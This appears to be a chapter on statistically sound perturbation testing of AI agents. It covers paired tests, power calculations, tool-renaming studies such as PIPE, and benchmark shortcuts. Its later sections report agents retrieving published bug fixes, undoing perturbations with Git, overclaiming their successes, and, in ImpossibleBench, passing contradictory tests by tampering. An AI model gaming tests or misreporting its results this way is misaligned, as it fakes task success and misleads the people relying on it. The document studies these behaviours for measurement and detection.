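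The size of the effect depends on the tasks. On 227 SWE-bench problems, increasing memory to five times the baseline raised scores by only 1.54 points. Terminal-Bench 4.0 has since used Anthropic's method to set its time, processor and memory limits, and it has fewer timeouts and errors than version 3.0.

In a perturbation test, both versions should have the same resource limits, set high enough that a modest change in them wouldn't affect the results. The tester should log crashes separately from failures and decide beforehand which kinds of crash call for a rerun. Discarding every crash is unsafe because the changed environment may have caused some of them, for example by leading the agent to use more memory. Comparing the crash rates of the two versions helps to catch this.

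Errors can also come from the company that hosts the model. Epoch AI, a research group, ran the same open models through different providers and found that some providers returned rate-limit errors or cut-off answers. These count as the model's failures unless the tester looks for them.

Comparing the original with itself is a good way to find problems like these. Kaplan (2026) did this for 40 model setups in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*. The 95% interval for the difference excluded zero in 2 of them, as expected from chance alone. But readings of one unmodified model varied by up to about 3 points between server instances, so both versions should run on the same servers.

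### Comparing the versions task by task

Comparing each task with its own variant can also make the estimate more precise, because differences in difficulty between tasks cancel out. For task i, let dᵢ be the agent's success rate in the original minus its success rate in the variant. With n tasks, the estimated fall is the mean of these differences, d̄, and Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives its 95% interval as

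d̄ ± 1.96 × s/√n,

where s is the standard deviation of the dᵢ. If the agent attempts each task several times, dᵢ uses the average for that task. Treating all the runs as independent would make the result look more precise than it is.

In an invented example, an agent attempts the original and the variant of 108 tasks once each. It succeeds only on the original in 13 tasks and only on the variant in 2. The estimated fall in success rate is 11/108, or about 10 percentage points, with an interval from about 3 to 17 points. The tester can be fairly confident that the change lowered the success rate, but the size of the fall is uncertain.

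McNemar's test uses the same data to check whether chance could explain the result. It leaves out the 93 tasks where nothing changed. If the perturbation had no effect, each of the 15 flips would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least as uneven as 13 to 2 would occur about 0.7% of the time.

The interval also assumes that the tasks are independent. Ten rewordings of one booking request, or ten bugs from one code repository, tend to succeed and fail together, so they carry less information than ten unrelated tasks. Miller found that allowing for this tripled the standard error (the typical size of the chance error in an average) on a reading test with many questions about each passage. Treating each group as the unit of analysis, as Nguyen does with repositories, corrects for this.

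Success rates can miss a change in how the agent works. *Consistency as a Testable Property* (Raj, Krishna and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test for sequences of actions. The tester runs the original task and a perturbed variant several times each, then scores the similarity of every pair of runs. If the perturbation has no effect, an original run should resemble a variant run as closely as it resembles another original run. This comparison allows for ordinary variation between runs. The paper's separate test of final outputs starts by assuming perfect agreement, so an agent whose outputs vary between identical runs would fail it even without a perturbation.

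### How many runs a test needs

Before starting, the tester should decide how small an effect is worth finding. Suppose it is a fall from 80% to 70%, and the tester wants an 80% chance of detecting it (80% power) while accepting a 5% chance of a false alarm. The number of runs is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × V/δ² ≈ 7.85 × V/δ²,

where δ is the size of the fall, 0.10, and V is the variance of the difference between one run of each version. The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% power.

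If the two versions use unrelated tasks, V = 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.37, and the test needs about 290 runs per version, or 580 in all.

Now suppose the tester runs both versions on the same tasks, and 12% of tasks flip from success to failure while 2% flip the other way. The net fall is still 10 points, but V is only 0.12 + 0.02 − 0.10² = 0.13. The formula gives 102 pairs. The usual formula for McNemar's test, which is slightly more cautious, gives

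n = (1.96 × √0.14 + 0.84 × √0.13)²/0.10² ≈ 108 pairs,

or 216 runs.

This saving depends on tasks differing a lot in difficulty and on the agent giving fairly steady results on each one. If the agent had an 80% chance on every task in the original and 70% on every task in the variant, 24% of tasks would flip to failure and 14% to success. V would be 0.37 again, and pairing would gain nothing. A pilot that runs the original twice on every task will show how steady the results are. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) proposes reporting this as an intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in results that comes from differences between tasks. It is 0 for the agent with the same 80% chance on every task, and 1 for an agent that gets the same result every time it repeats a task.

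### Why repeated runs don't replace more tasks

A paired test with 108 pairs needs 108 different tasks, which is more than Terminal-Bench 2.0 has and over five times as many as *ReliabilityBench*. Running 20 tasks several times each does not provide that many independent pairs.

Miller's analysis shows the limit of this. If the agent attempts each task K times in each version, the variance of the estimated difference is

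(ω² + (σ²_A + σ²_B)/K)/n.

The σ² terms are the run-to-run variances in the two versions, and repeating each task reduces their contribution. ω² measures how much the true effect varies from task to task, and only adding tasks reduces its contribution. In one of Miller's examples, with 198 tasks, going from one run per task to ten lowers the smallest difference the test can reliably detect from 13.2 points to 7.5. On the same assumptions, no number of repeats would lower it below about 6.6 points. Using the same total number of runs to test ten times as many tasks once each would lower it to about 4.2.

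A tester who tries too few tasks can miss an effect that appears on only some of them. Suppose a folder named "poc" changes the agent's behaviour on one task in ten, perhaps because only those tasks involve a login system. A tester who picks five tasks at random has a 59% chance of picking no affected ones, in which case running each of the five a thousand times would not reveal the effect. With 50 tasks, the chance of picking no affected ones is about 0.5%.

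Repeated runs of a task are enough when the question is only about that task, such as whether the azureuser account name affects which cloud provider the agent chooses in one workspace. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) tested this kind of detail with 52 runs of each setup on a single task. The results apply only to that task.

Repeated runs often help in other tests too. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found that when two models answer the same questions, run-to-run variation usually exceeds the variation due to the choice of questions. On a coding test with 164 questions, comparing models question by question and averaging over repeated runs cut the difference needed for significance from 11 points to between 2 and 4. A perturbation test compares an agent with itself, so it may gain at least as much. But Wang also criticises *Terminal-Bench* for error bars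 that reflect the variation between repeated runs but not the uncertainty from the choice of tasks.

In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, with typical variation, detecting a 2-point improvement takes about 9 runs per agent and detecting a 1-point improvement takes about 36. Each run is a full pass through 500 tasks, so 9 runs means 4,500 attempts per agent. The calculation covers only run-to-run variation, so the result holds for those 500 tasks and not necessarily for others like them.

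### Testing many features

If a tester checks 20 features at the 5% significance level and none of them matters, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%, assuming the tests are independent. Measuring several outcomes for one feature, such as login checks, documentation and error handling, also raises this chance because each outcome is another test.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. *Improving Repair Agents with Cause-Chain Diagnoses* (2026) applied it to ten paired comparisons of software-repair agents, and all ten remained significant. For 20 features the threshold becomes 0.25%, and the paired test above would need about 206 tasks instead of 108. A logistic regression that estimates many effects from the same runs can reduce the number of runs needed per feature, but it still needs a correction for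 multiple tests.

Researchers can save compute by screening many features on one set of tasks and confirming the most promising on a fresh set. The second step is essential because the largest effect in a screen is usually partly due to luck. In Nguyen's work on improving an agent, three changes led their screens by 1.0 to 6.2 points. On new tasks, two of them, including the one with the 6.2-point lead, scored slightly below the unchanged agent. The third gained 4.1 points, but its p-value of 0.04 was above the threshold of 0.025 that Nguyen had fixed in advance.

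Real effects also shrink when retested. When Kaplan fine-tuned a model on harmful advice, one measure fell by about 18 points in a preliminary run but by 12 on newly written questions. For a confirmation to count, the tester should write down the feature, the outcome, the expected direction, the number of tasks and the analysis before running it. The tester should then report the result from the fresh tasks, not the average of the original and fresh tasks.

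### When no difference appears

A result that isn't significant may only mean the test was too small. Epoch AI tried different prompts and temperatures on a science test, and one model's average score ranged from 74% to 80%. The differences weren't significant, but with only 198 questions, the test could easily have missed a real effect of several points.

The change may also have failed to reach the agent. Epoch AI found that one provider didn't receive the correct setting for how much the model should reason, so the model performed the same at all three levels. A tester who looked only at the scores might have concluded that reasoning effort didn't matter.

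To support a claim that a feature makes no important difference, the tester needs an equivalence margin, which is the largest difference too small to matter. If the 90% interval for the difference lies entirely inside the margin, the tester can rule out larger effects in both directions, with a 5% risk of error in each. Suppose that in a test with 108 pairs, 8 tasks flip to failure and 6 to success. The estimated fall in the success rate is about 2 percentage points, and the 90% interval runs from a rise of 4 points to a fall of 8. This interval fits inside a margin of 10 points but not a margin of 5.

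The tester has to set the margin before measuring, or they can choose one that the interval happens to fit. The margin should depend on how much harm a difference would do, so a company might accept 10 points for the amount of documentation but only 1 point for a missing login check. Kaplan used 5 points as a reference but states that it was not fixed before the measurements, which makes it weaker support for a claim of no effect.

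Showing equivalence within a narrow margin takes a lot of data. If the true difference is zero and 14% of tasks flip by chance, equally in both directions, a test needs about 480 pairs to have an 80% chance of showing equivalence within 5 points. Nguyen's largest experiment used 231 tasks and 4,620 runs to test four small differences between the prompts sent by a local setup and those sent by a competition's scorer. None had a detectable effect on the success rate, but after allowing for all four comparisons, the intervals still included drops of up to 5.1 points.

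## Renaming tools and changing interfaces

An agent that shops online with a tool called "click" may understand what clicking does, or it may only have learned to write the word "click" at certain points. It gets the same score either way, as long as the tool keeps its name. In *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2026) introduced a test to distinguish the two, called PIPE (Perturb Interface Protocol for Evaluation). They ran it in 16 environments from the AgentBench and AgentGym collections, including online shops, household simulations, databases and text games.

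Some researchers were suspicious of trajectory fine-tuning, a common training method in which developers record a strong model working through tasks and then train a smaller model to imitate the recordings. The recordings and the later test usually share tool names, so the smaller model can raise its score by memorising those names.

### How PIPE works

PIPE places a layer of software between the agent and the environment. The layer replaces the name of each action in the text that the agent reads, then translates the agent's calls back into the original names, so the environment itself doesn't change. In one variant the new names are synonyms. In AgentBench's shop, WebShop, "search" becomes "query" and "click" becomes "select". In the other variant the new names are meaningless symbols such as z1 and z2. The agent still gets a description of what each action does. If it uses an old name,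 it gets an error, and in AgentGym's shop the error includes the correct new name.

The agent should do equally well under all three sets of names. If s₀ is its score with the original names, s₁ with synonyms and s₂ with symbols, the gap is

s₀ − (s₁ + s₂)/2.

New names might make the task harder for any agent, so Gu and colleagues used agents that had not trained on the recordings as controls. If the controls keep their scores and the agents trained on the recordings don't, that training probably caused the drop.

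| Environment | Agent | Original names | Synonyms | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop (AgentBench) | AgentLM-14b, trained | 61.2 | 4.4 | 3.1 |
| | GPT-3.5 | 46.0 | 56.4 | 50.5 |
| | GPT-4o-mini | 48.3 | 44.3 | 38.3 |
| | GPT-5-mini | 36.2 | 34.2 | 1.3 |
| SciWorld (AgentGym) | Gemma3-12b, before training | 38.7 | 35.8 | 29.7 |
| | Gemma3-12b, after training | 84.7 | 57.1 | 50.6 |
| | Qwen3-14b, before training | 54.6 | 51.2 | 50.3 |
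| | Qwen3-14b, after training | 81.2 | 65.5 | 54.5 |

AgentLM-14b's score in WebShop fell from 61.2 to 4.4 with synonyms as names and 3.1 with symbols. All three controls handled the synonyms, so those names didn't make shopping much harder in general. But the controls are OpenAI models, while AgentLM-14b is a fine-tuned version of Meta's much weaker Llama 2. Plain Llama 2 might have struggled with unfamiliar names too, and the paper has no PIPE scores for it.

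The AgentGym results don't have this problem, because Gu and colleagues fine-tuned four open models themselves and tested each one before and after. In SciWorld, a text simulation of science experiments, renaming lowered scores by 4 to 7 points before training and by 21 to 31 points after it. Training raised Gemma3-12b's score by 46 points with the original names and by 21 points with the new ones. Across the four models, 30% to 46% of the gain remained under the new names, so the models did learn something about the tasks, but more than half of the apparent improvement depended on the names.

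The recordings of failed runs fit this explanation. In AgentGym's shop, one trained agent tried to "click" on a filter for a shirt, got an error that gave "press" as the right word, and then tried to "click" on a size. In SciWorld with synonyms, Gemma3-4b used old names about 13 times per task after training, up from 0.15 before.

### Results that don't fit

The WebShop score of GPT-5-mini, one of the controls, fell from 36.2 to 1.3 when symbols replaced the original names. In AgentGym's version of the shop, its score fell from 21.9 to about 7 with either synonyms or symbols. The new names may have made the task harder for this model, or it may have written its calls in a format that the software couldn't read. Either way, a large drop with symbols in WebShop is weak evidence that an agent memorised names in training. The synonym results are much stronger evidence about AgentLM-14b, because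 no control lost more than 4 points with synonyms in WebShop.

Some controls did better after the renaming. The untrained Qwen3-8b rose from 46.8 to 71.1 in BabyAI, a grid world, when symbols replaced the names of its actions. New names therefore affect agents in ways unrelated to these recordings.

PIPE's renaming changed different things in different environments. In TextCraft, a crafting game, the software replaced the old words throughout the instructions, so the agent reads that it can "z1 an object" from "the z2". This damages the description that should have helped the agent understand the symbols. In ALFWorld, AgentBench's household simulation, PIPE changes only the labels that the agent must write before its reasoning and its action, for example from "THOUGHT" to "THINK", and renames no tools. AgentLM-14b's score there fell from 40 to 30 with new words and to 0 with symbols because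 it failed to follow the output format.

The tables give no error bars, but the task counts allow a rough estimate of the uncertainty. WebShop and SciWorld have 200 tasks each, so the 95% interval for the difference between two scores is at most about ±10 points, and chance can't explain the falls there. The Movie and Weather environments have only 20 tasks each, so one task is worth 5 points and the interval can be as wide as about ±31. The paper lists 50 tasks for AgentBench's ALFWorld, but the scores move in steps of 5, which suggests that there were really 20. In Movie, symbols raised the untrained Gemma3-4b's score from 40 to 75 and lowered the trained one's from 60 to 25. Each change is only seven tasks, and with dozens of comparisons on such small sets, one or two changes of that size would not be surprising.

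Gu and colleagues suggest that agents learn what tools do when they have few tools and many recordings to learn from, and otherwise memorise the tools' names. SciWorld, with 26 actions, fits this explanation. The largest collapse in the study was in AgentBench's WebShop, which has only two actions, so the number of tools can't explain it. The number of recordings might. AgentBench has 351 for its shop, while AgentGym has 3,930 for its own, and three of the four models trained on AgentGym's recordings had gaps of only 4 to 9 points there. But the base models also differ, so this is mostly a guess.

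### Interface Reliance: which name the agent prefers

PIPE tests what an agent does when the old names no longer work. Gu and colleagues also tested what it does when it has a choice. They offered each action under its original name and a synonym, made clear that the two were equivalent, and counted how often the agent used each. If the agent uses original names oₖ times and synonyms sₖ times in task k, its Interface Reliance over K tasks is the geometric mean

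IR = [(o₁ + 1)/(s₁ + 1) × … × (o_K + 1)/(s_K + 1)]^(1/K).

A value of 1 means no overall preference, and a higher value means the agent prefers the original names. Adding 1 to each count avoids division by zero.

Suppose an agent uses the original names 5, 3 and 4 times in three tasks, and the synonyms 0, 1 and 4 times. Adding one to each count gives ratios of 6/1 = 6, 4/2 = 2 and 5/5 = 1. Their geometric mean is the cube root of 12, or about 2.3.

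An ordinary average would give 3 in this example, and it can be much more misleading in others. Agents tend to stick with whichever name they use first in a task. An agent that uses the original name all five times in one task and the synonym all five times in another has no overall preference. Its ratios are 6 and 1/6, which have an ordinary average of 3.1 but a geometric mean of 1.

A model may also favour whichever name comes first in the prompt, so Gu and colleagues ran every task twice, once with the original names first and once with the synonyms first, and averaged the results. An agent that always chose the first name would get a value of 1.

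In SciWorld, the four models had values between 0.2 and 0.9 before training and between 2.7 and 7.7 after it. But in AgentBench's WebShop, the mid-sized AgentLM had a value of 1.00, even though its score collapsed when the old names stopped working. Perhaps it could use the new names only while the old ones were also in the prompt. It may also have made few valid calls, since a task in which the agent uses neither name contributes (0 + 1)/(0 + 1) = 1. The raw counts would help distinguish these explanations, so a tester should publish them with the ratio.

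Interface Reliance also depends on the length of the task. An agent that only uses the original name scores 6 after five calls and 21 after twenty. Comparing agents within one environment is therefore safer than comparing environments.

The measure is useful during training. Gu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on AgentBench's recordings for eight passes and tested it after each one. In the database environment, early training raised the score with the original names, but the scores with new names fell and Interface Reliance rose. Later, the scores with new names recovered and reliance fell slightly. A developer who watched only the ordinary score would have missed this and might have kept an early version that depended heavily on the names. More training doesn't reliably remove this dependence. In SciWorld, the gap between scores with the original and new names remained through all eight passes.

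### When an action's effect changes

PIPE renames actions without changing what they do. *StressWeb* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested a more drastic change, making some buttons and links require a double click instead of the usual single click. Eight models attempted 149 tasks on ten websites built for the study, including a shop, a calendar and an email service. They attempted each task on the clean site and under six kinds of disturbance, two of which used the double-click rule. One version explained the rule on the page. In the other, a single click only selected the item, and the agent had to work out that it needed to double-click.

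| Condition | Average share of checkpoints passed (%) |
|---|---|
| Clean site | 54.3 |
| Clutter in the page's code | 49.8 |
| Actions that fail at random | 46.1 |
| Distorted layout | 45.8 |
| Pop-ups | 43.0 |
| Double click, explained | 31.3 |
| Double click, unexplained | 26.2 |

The checkpoints are intermediate goals, such as reaching the right page or filling in a form. Computer science graduate students passed all of them in every condition. Under the unexplained rule, they needed 7.7 steps on average, compared with 7.0 on the clean sites. The agents often got stuck, and one repeated the same action 92 times in a row. They also misjudged their results, claiming up to 5.3 times as many successes as they achieved.

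The table doesn't rank how much agents depend on incidental features, because its disturbances differ in kind and strength. The new click rule changes the correct action, so an agent must double-click to reach the same end state. Expecting one click to open a link is hardly a fault, since nearly every website works that way. The click rule can also stop an agent from getting past the first page, while an occasional pop-up slows it down.

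The explained version is the fairer test because the agent has the information it needs on the page. The explanation raised the average score by only 5 points. It raised Claude Opus 4.5's score by 10 points and GLM-4.6V's by almost nothing, so most of the models made poor use of a relevant instruction. The unexplained version tests whether an agent can learn a rule from its own failed attempts, which is a different but valuable ability.

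Anyone who repeats this test should also check that the agent's controls can produce a double click. The students' results show that the sites worked with a mouse, but two separate click commands, several seconds apart, might not register as a double click. A script that completes the tasks through the agent's own controls would confirm that those controls are sufficient.

### Rewriting the code that a coding agent reads

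A coding agent's environment includes thousands of names that somebody could have chosen differently. In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) changed such names in the repositories of SWE-bench Verified, so that a class called QuerySet might become LedgerSuite. They also reworded the bug reports, reordered functions within files and rewrote the code near each bug without changing its behaviour. Together, the four changes lowered four models' success rates by 6.0 to 14.4 percentage points. Renaming caused the largest fall of any single change.

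LedgerSuite is a worse name than QuerySet for a set of database queries, so the change may have made the code harder to understand. Chen and colleagues checked this by making the same changes to tasks that were newer than the models. Success rates held up on these tasks, although the agents needed more steps. The newer tasks serve as a control, like PIPE's untrained agents. If the changes had made bugs much harder to fix, success should have fallen on the newer tasks too, so the models more likely remembered the older repositories. Separately, human experts gave each model a task's ID and parts of its bug report, but no code. For more than 65% of the tasks, the model could recall details such as the affected files or the logic of the fix.

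Other studies found smaller effects. In *A Jagged Frontier*, Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested 14 kinds of code change, such as swapping the branches of an if-statement or renaming local variables. They ran each of 54 tasks 20 times in the original repository and once in each of 20 random variants. Across 16 combinations of model, harness and benchmark, the largest average fall in score was 6.7 points. Six falls were statistically significant, when chance alone would produce about one. No model was consistently the most robust. Qwen 3.6-27B, for example, was among the best in one harness and the worst in another. Costs also rose by up to 22.9% on the changed code.

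Some of these variants contained decoys, pieces of unused code that included words from the bug report. When there were too many decoys, agents often noticed and used Git to restore the original repository, so Mahmud and colleagues limited the number. A tester should check for this before counting a run, because an agent that undoes the perturbation is no longer working in the variant.

In the master's thesis *Are AI Agents for Code Robust to Metamorphic Transformations?*, Drăgoi (2026) found no significant loss. Drăgoi ran Claude Code and Codex ten times on each version of 25 Java tasks. The altered versions renamed about 900 items per task, and some also changed the control flow and the order of methods. The largest change in average score was a rise of 2.6 points for Claude Code, which was smaller than the standard deviation across identical runs (3.6 points for Claude Code and 10.6 for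 Codex). With a margin of 2.5 points, Drăgoi could confirm that the versions were equivalent for 19 of 25 tasks with Claude Code and 13 of 24 with Codex.

The thesis scores agents by the share of a project's tests that pass, including the many that passed before the agent did anything. Most tasks have between 100 and 400 tests, so an agent that fails to fix the bug may lose only a few points. The result is therefore weaker evidence of robustness than it first appears. The agents' model calls cost about $1,200, which gives an idea of how expensive it is to look for small effects.

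Familiarity could explain why the three studies' results differ. Performance fell most when files, classes and functions were renamed in a benchmark that the models partly remembered. Mahmud and colleagues took about half of their tasks from the same benchmark but renamed only local variables, which left the most recognisable names in place. Agents can also search the code, run tests and correct their mistakes, which a model that answers in one go can't do. Drăgoi cites a study of such models in which similar changes reduced successful repairs by 4.1% to 16.0%.

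### Where these dependencies come from

Imitation is one source, since an agent that copies recordings also copies the tool names in them. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied reinforcement learning, in which the agent tries things for itself and is rewarded for correct answers. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 500 factual questions, which usually call for a web search, and 500 maths problems, which usually call for Python. In each training run, they added an irrelevant cue to one of the two groups, such as the tag "[WEB_INDEX_742]" at the start of every factual question.

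They then added the tag to maths problems, where searching the web doesn't help. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the model's search rate was 40.1% with the tag and 0.9% without it, a difference of 39.2 percentage points. The same model trained without the tag showed a difference of only 1.4 points. The tag-trained model's accuracy hardly changed (83.0% with the tag and 84.4% without) because it could ignore the search results and still solve the problem. A tester who checked only the final answers would have missed the dependency.

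Yang and colleagues attached cues about programming, such as the header of a Python notebook, to the maths problems. These cues had no comparable effect, and did not make the model use Python much more on factual questions. Yang and colleagues think this is because a cue becomes linked to a tool only if the model is learning to use that tool well. During training, accuracy on factual questions rose from about 45% to 75%, while accuracy on maths stayed between 45% and 50%.

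The meaning of the cue seems to matter too. When the researchers attached the programming cues to factual questions, which the model did learn to answer, the cues raised searches on maths problems by at most 3.5 points. The model apparently linked searching with a tag about a web index much more readily than with a tag about Python.

The link also had to be fairly consistent. When at least 80% of the training examples with one of the cues were factual questions, that cue raised searches on the harder maths problems by 12 to 22 points. At 70%, the effect disappeared. However, 80% may not be a general threshold, since the study used one small model and trained it once in each condition. The explanation based on competence is also uncertain, because the study had only one task that the model learned well and one that it didn't, and the tasks differed in other ways.

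Yang and colleagues removed the effect by changing the reward. Another model, GPT-5 Nano, judged whether each tool call was necessary, and the agent lost half a point of reward for each unnecessary one. The cue then changed the search rate by 0.3 points or less, and accuracy did not fall. This method works when the developer knows which decision to supervise and has a judge that can assess it. It would not remove a dependency that affects a different decision, such as whether the agent adds a login check.

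### Training on varied environments

Robotics has a more general remedy called domain randomisation. Developers vary features such as lighting, textures and friction during training so that a robot can't rely on any one setting. *AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tries the same approach with language models that use tools.

The first tests covered 21 models, 199 short tasks and 22 kinds of change. Typos and rewordings lowered success by less than 5 points. Misleading information about the tools, such as a wrong tool with "_Fast" in its name, lowered it by about 40 points on average, and errors when running a tool lowered it by about 30. Larger models were not consistently better at handling either problem.

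Zhou and colleagues then took an existing reinforcement learning method for a 3-billion-parameter model and replaced its roughly 4,000 clean training examples with randomly altered ones. Success on unchanged tasks stayed at about 64%. The losses from misleading tool information and from tool errors each shrank by about a quarter, from 45.0 to 33.1 points and from 31.5 to 23.1 points. The loss from duplicate or very similar tools didn't shrink (14.3 points before and 14.7 after), although the training included examples of them. These results come from one small model.

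The improvement on tool errors is surprising because the training contained no tool errors. The recorded failures suggest that the model became more persistent. The original model failed 808 times after an error, and in 380 of those it gave up without making another call. The retrained model failed 702 times and gave up in about 240. Persistence is sensible after a timeout, but the benchmark also rewards retrying after the service refuses access, when stopping to tell the user might be better.

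Another experiment tested whether training on some kinds of change helps with others. When given misleading tool information, the original model succeeded 18.8% of the time. Training on other kinds of change raised this to 23.0%, and a training set of the same size that also included misleading information raised it to 30.3%. Most of the gain came from training on the kind of change being tested, as with the robot models trained on LIBERO-Plus. A fair test of such training should therefore include kinds of change that the training left out.

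## Closing a suspected shortcut or making honest success impossible

SWE-bench and several related benchmarks consist of real bugs that developers have already fixed. The agent gets the bug report and the project as it was before the fix, and succeeds if its repair passes a set of tests. The developers' fix is usually still on the public web, and sometimes a copy remains in the repository's history. An agent that finds the fix scores as well as one that works out the repair itself. Looking up the fix is therefore a shortcut, a way to score well without using the ability the benchmark should measure.

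A tester who suspects a shortcut can close it and see how far the score falls. Alternatively, the tester can leave the shortcut open and change the task so that an honest agent has to fail.

### Sealing the history and the web

In 2026 Cursor, a company that sells a coding agent, closed this shortcut for its own model, Composer 2.5, and for several models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* describes how Cursor replaced the repository's history with a single snapshot before each run and restored the real history only for scoring. Cursor also blocked internet access, except for approved sites that supply software packages.

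On SWE-bench Pro, Opus 4.8 Max (Anthropic's Opus 4.8 at its highest effort setting) fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and Composer 2.5 fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. The older Opus 4.6 changed by less than a point. With 731 tasks, chance would rarely produce a gap of more than about 4 points, so both large falls are real. Cursor has a commercial interest in how these models compare, but its own model, Composer, fell the most, and the company says it doesn't consider Composer's ordinary score on this benchmark reliable.

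On SWE-bench Multilingual, which has 300 tasks in nine programming languages, Opus 4.8 lost 8 to 9 points at its two highest effort settings and 4 to 5 points at the three lower ones. Perhaps an agent that works longer is more likely to come across the published fix.

### Using a shortcut and needing it

The fall in the score shows how much Opus's score depended on the shortcut, but not how often Opus used it. To find that out, Cursor had an AI auditor read 731 of Opus 4.8 Max's runs without seeing whether they had passed. The auditor concluded that Opus had retrieved the known fix in 63% of its successful runs.

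Opus used a published fix in 63% of the successes behind its 87.1% score, which is about 55 points. If it had needed the fix each time, closing the shortcut would have lowered its score to about 32%. With the shortcut closed it scored 73.0%, so it had often looked up answers to bugs that it could fix by itself.

Use and need can be written as two separate quantities:

use = P(success with the shortcut | do(shortcut open))

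need = P(success | do(shortcut open)) − P(success | do(shortcut closed))

For Opus 4.8 Max, use was about 55 points and need about 14. If its results on the other tasks stayed the same, then in the sealed environment it solved about three-quarters of the tasks on which it had retrieved the fix in the open one. Results vary between runs, so some of its successes in the sealed environment may have been on tasks it had failed in the open one. But even if it solved all of those tasks, it must still have solved about half of the tasks on which it had retrieved the fix.

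In *Shortcutting the Fix*, Ludwig, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in three open models on SWE-bench Multilingual. They removed the later history from every task, then ran each model with and without network access.

| Agent | Score with the web open (%) | Use (points) | Score with the web closed (%) | Need (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 Max (SWE-bench Pro) | 87.1 | about 55 | 73.0 | 14.1 |
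| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 89.6 | 72.1 | 76.9 | 12.7 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 87.7 | 63.9 | 75.1 | 12.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 80.6 | 35.7 | 71.2 | 9.4 |

The figures for use depend on AI judges, which make mistakes. In *ProgramBench* (2026), which gave agents internet access but forbade them to cheat, nine judges disagreed on 40% to 57% of the tasks that the three stronger models attempted. Published fixes seem easier to spot. In *Shortcutting the Fix*, two of the researchers checked 100 of Qwen's runs with the web open and agreed with the judges 93% of the time about whether a shortcut had succeeded. Even if Cursor's auditor made many mistakes, use would still exceed need as long as Opus had retrieved the fix in more than 16% of its successes.

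A company that wants to know how well an agent will repair its private code should look at the agent's score with the shortcut closed, since nobody has published fixes for that code. If the company is worried about the agent searching places it should leave alone, it should look at how often the agent takes the shortcut when it is open. A small fall in the score after the shortcut is closed should not reassure it much, because an agent can take a shortcut constantly and still score almost as well without it.

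### What else changes when the web is closed

Blocking the web can also remove legitimate help. *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* (2026) reports that blocking it during testing left the agent unable to open pages or images linked in some bug reports. Some of the 14 points that Opus lost may therefore have come from honest research.

One way to estimate this loss is to block web access on tasks that have no published answer. DeepSWE, a benchmark of original tasks, nearly meets this condition. When Ludwig and colleagues blocked web access on DeepSWE, the three models' scores fell by 1.5 to 4.4 points, and some of that drop may still have come from losing shortcuts. Honest use of the web therefore probably added only a few points to these models' scores, though Opus may have made better use of it.

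Memory biases the estimate the other way, so the score with the web closed can still overstate what the model can work out for itself. The model may have seen the fix in training, and changing the environment can't remove that knowledge. The judges found that Qwen reconstructed published code from memory in 33.9% of its runs with the web closed, up from 20.7% with the web open.

Ludwig and colleagues also instructed agents to write their own solution, leave the published code alone and not reproduce it from memory. The share of runs in which the judges saw an attempted shortcut fell from 59–91% to 9–14%. With the web still open, the three models scored 76.9%, 75.3% and 73.4%, within about 2 points of their scores with the web closed and no instruction. Two quite different ways of closing the shortcut gave nearly the same scores, which makes both results more believable. But the instruction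 may have reduced recall less than it seems, because the judges could detect recall only from what a model wrote in its reasoning, and a model might have kept recalling the code without mentioning it.

Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, found that nearly every model tested still searched for the answer even when the environment was sealed to close the shortcut, although Opus 4.8 did not.

How much a model appears to need a shortcut also depends on the harness and the prompt. Opus 4.6 lost less than a point on SWE-bench Pro in Cursor's test, but it lost 6.9 points in *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues, 2026), which cleaned only the history. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.7 lost 8.0 points on SWE-bench Multilingual when only the later history was removed, whereas Cursor measured falls of 1.6 to 5.1 points after closing both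 the history and the web. Cursor also notes that agents took shortcuts more often when the prompt told them to keep working without stopping. A model may also fail to exploit an open shortcut. The model in *SWE-Master* (2026) did slightly worse with unrestricted access to the history commands, perhaps because it had never learned to use them in this way. A tester therefore shouldn't assume that a small gap found with one model in one set-up will hold for other models or set-ups.

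### Making honest success impossible

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) made honest success impossible instead. It adapted mutation testing by introducing faults into the tests rather than the program, so that the tests contradicted the written specification. An agent that follows the specification can't pass these tests, so any pass should mean that the agent violated it.

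Suppose the specification asks for a function f that doubles a number, and one test checks that f(2) is 4. In a "one-off" mutation, the test expects 5 instead, so a program can pass by giving a wrong answer. In a "conflicting" mutation, the original check stays and a second check expects f(2) to be 5. No ordinary function can satisfy both checks, so to pass, an agent has to tamper with the tests or write code that treats them specially.

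This is a sensitivity relation. The agent should pass the tests in the original task, but in the mutated one it should leave a test failing and explain why, just as the agent booking Bob's flight should report a failure when the booking service refuses every request.

### Checking that the task is really contradictory

Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the mutations, and some didn't work. To find these, Zhong and colleagues ran each mutated SWE-bench test on the developers' correct fix and on the unrepaired program, both of which should fail. They discarded any mutation that either program passed, which removed 8.8% of one-off mutations and 3.4% of conflicting ones. They couldn't do the same for LiveCodeBench, a set of shorter programming problems, because it has no standard solutions.

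This filter misses test files that don't run, since those fail every program. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) later excluded 54 of the 348 one-off SWE-bench tasks and 66 of the 348 conflicting ones because the mutation had broken the test file, for example by stopping it from compiling. An agent can't pass such a test by fitting its program to the wrong answer, so including these tasks probably makes the measured violation rates too low.

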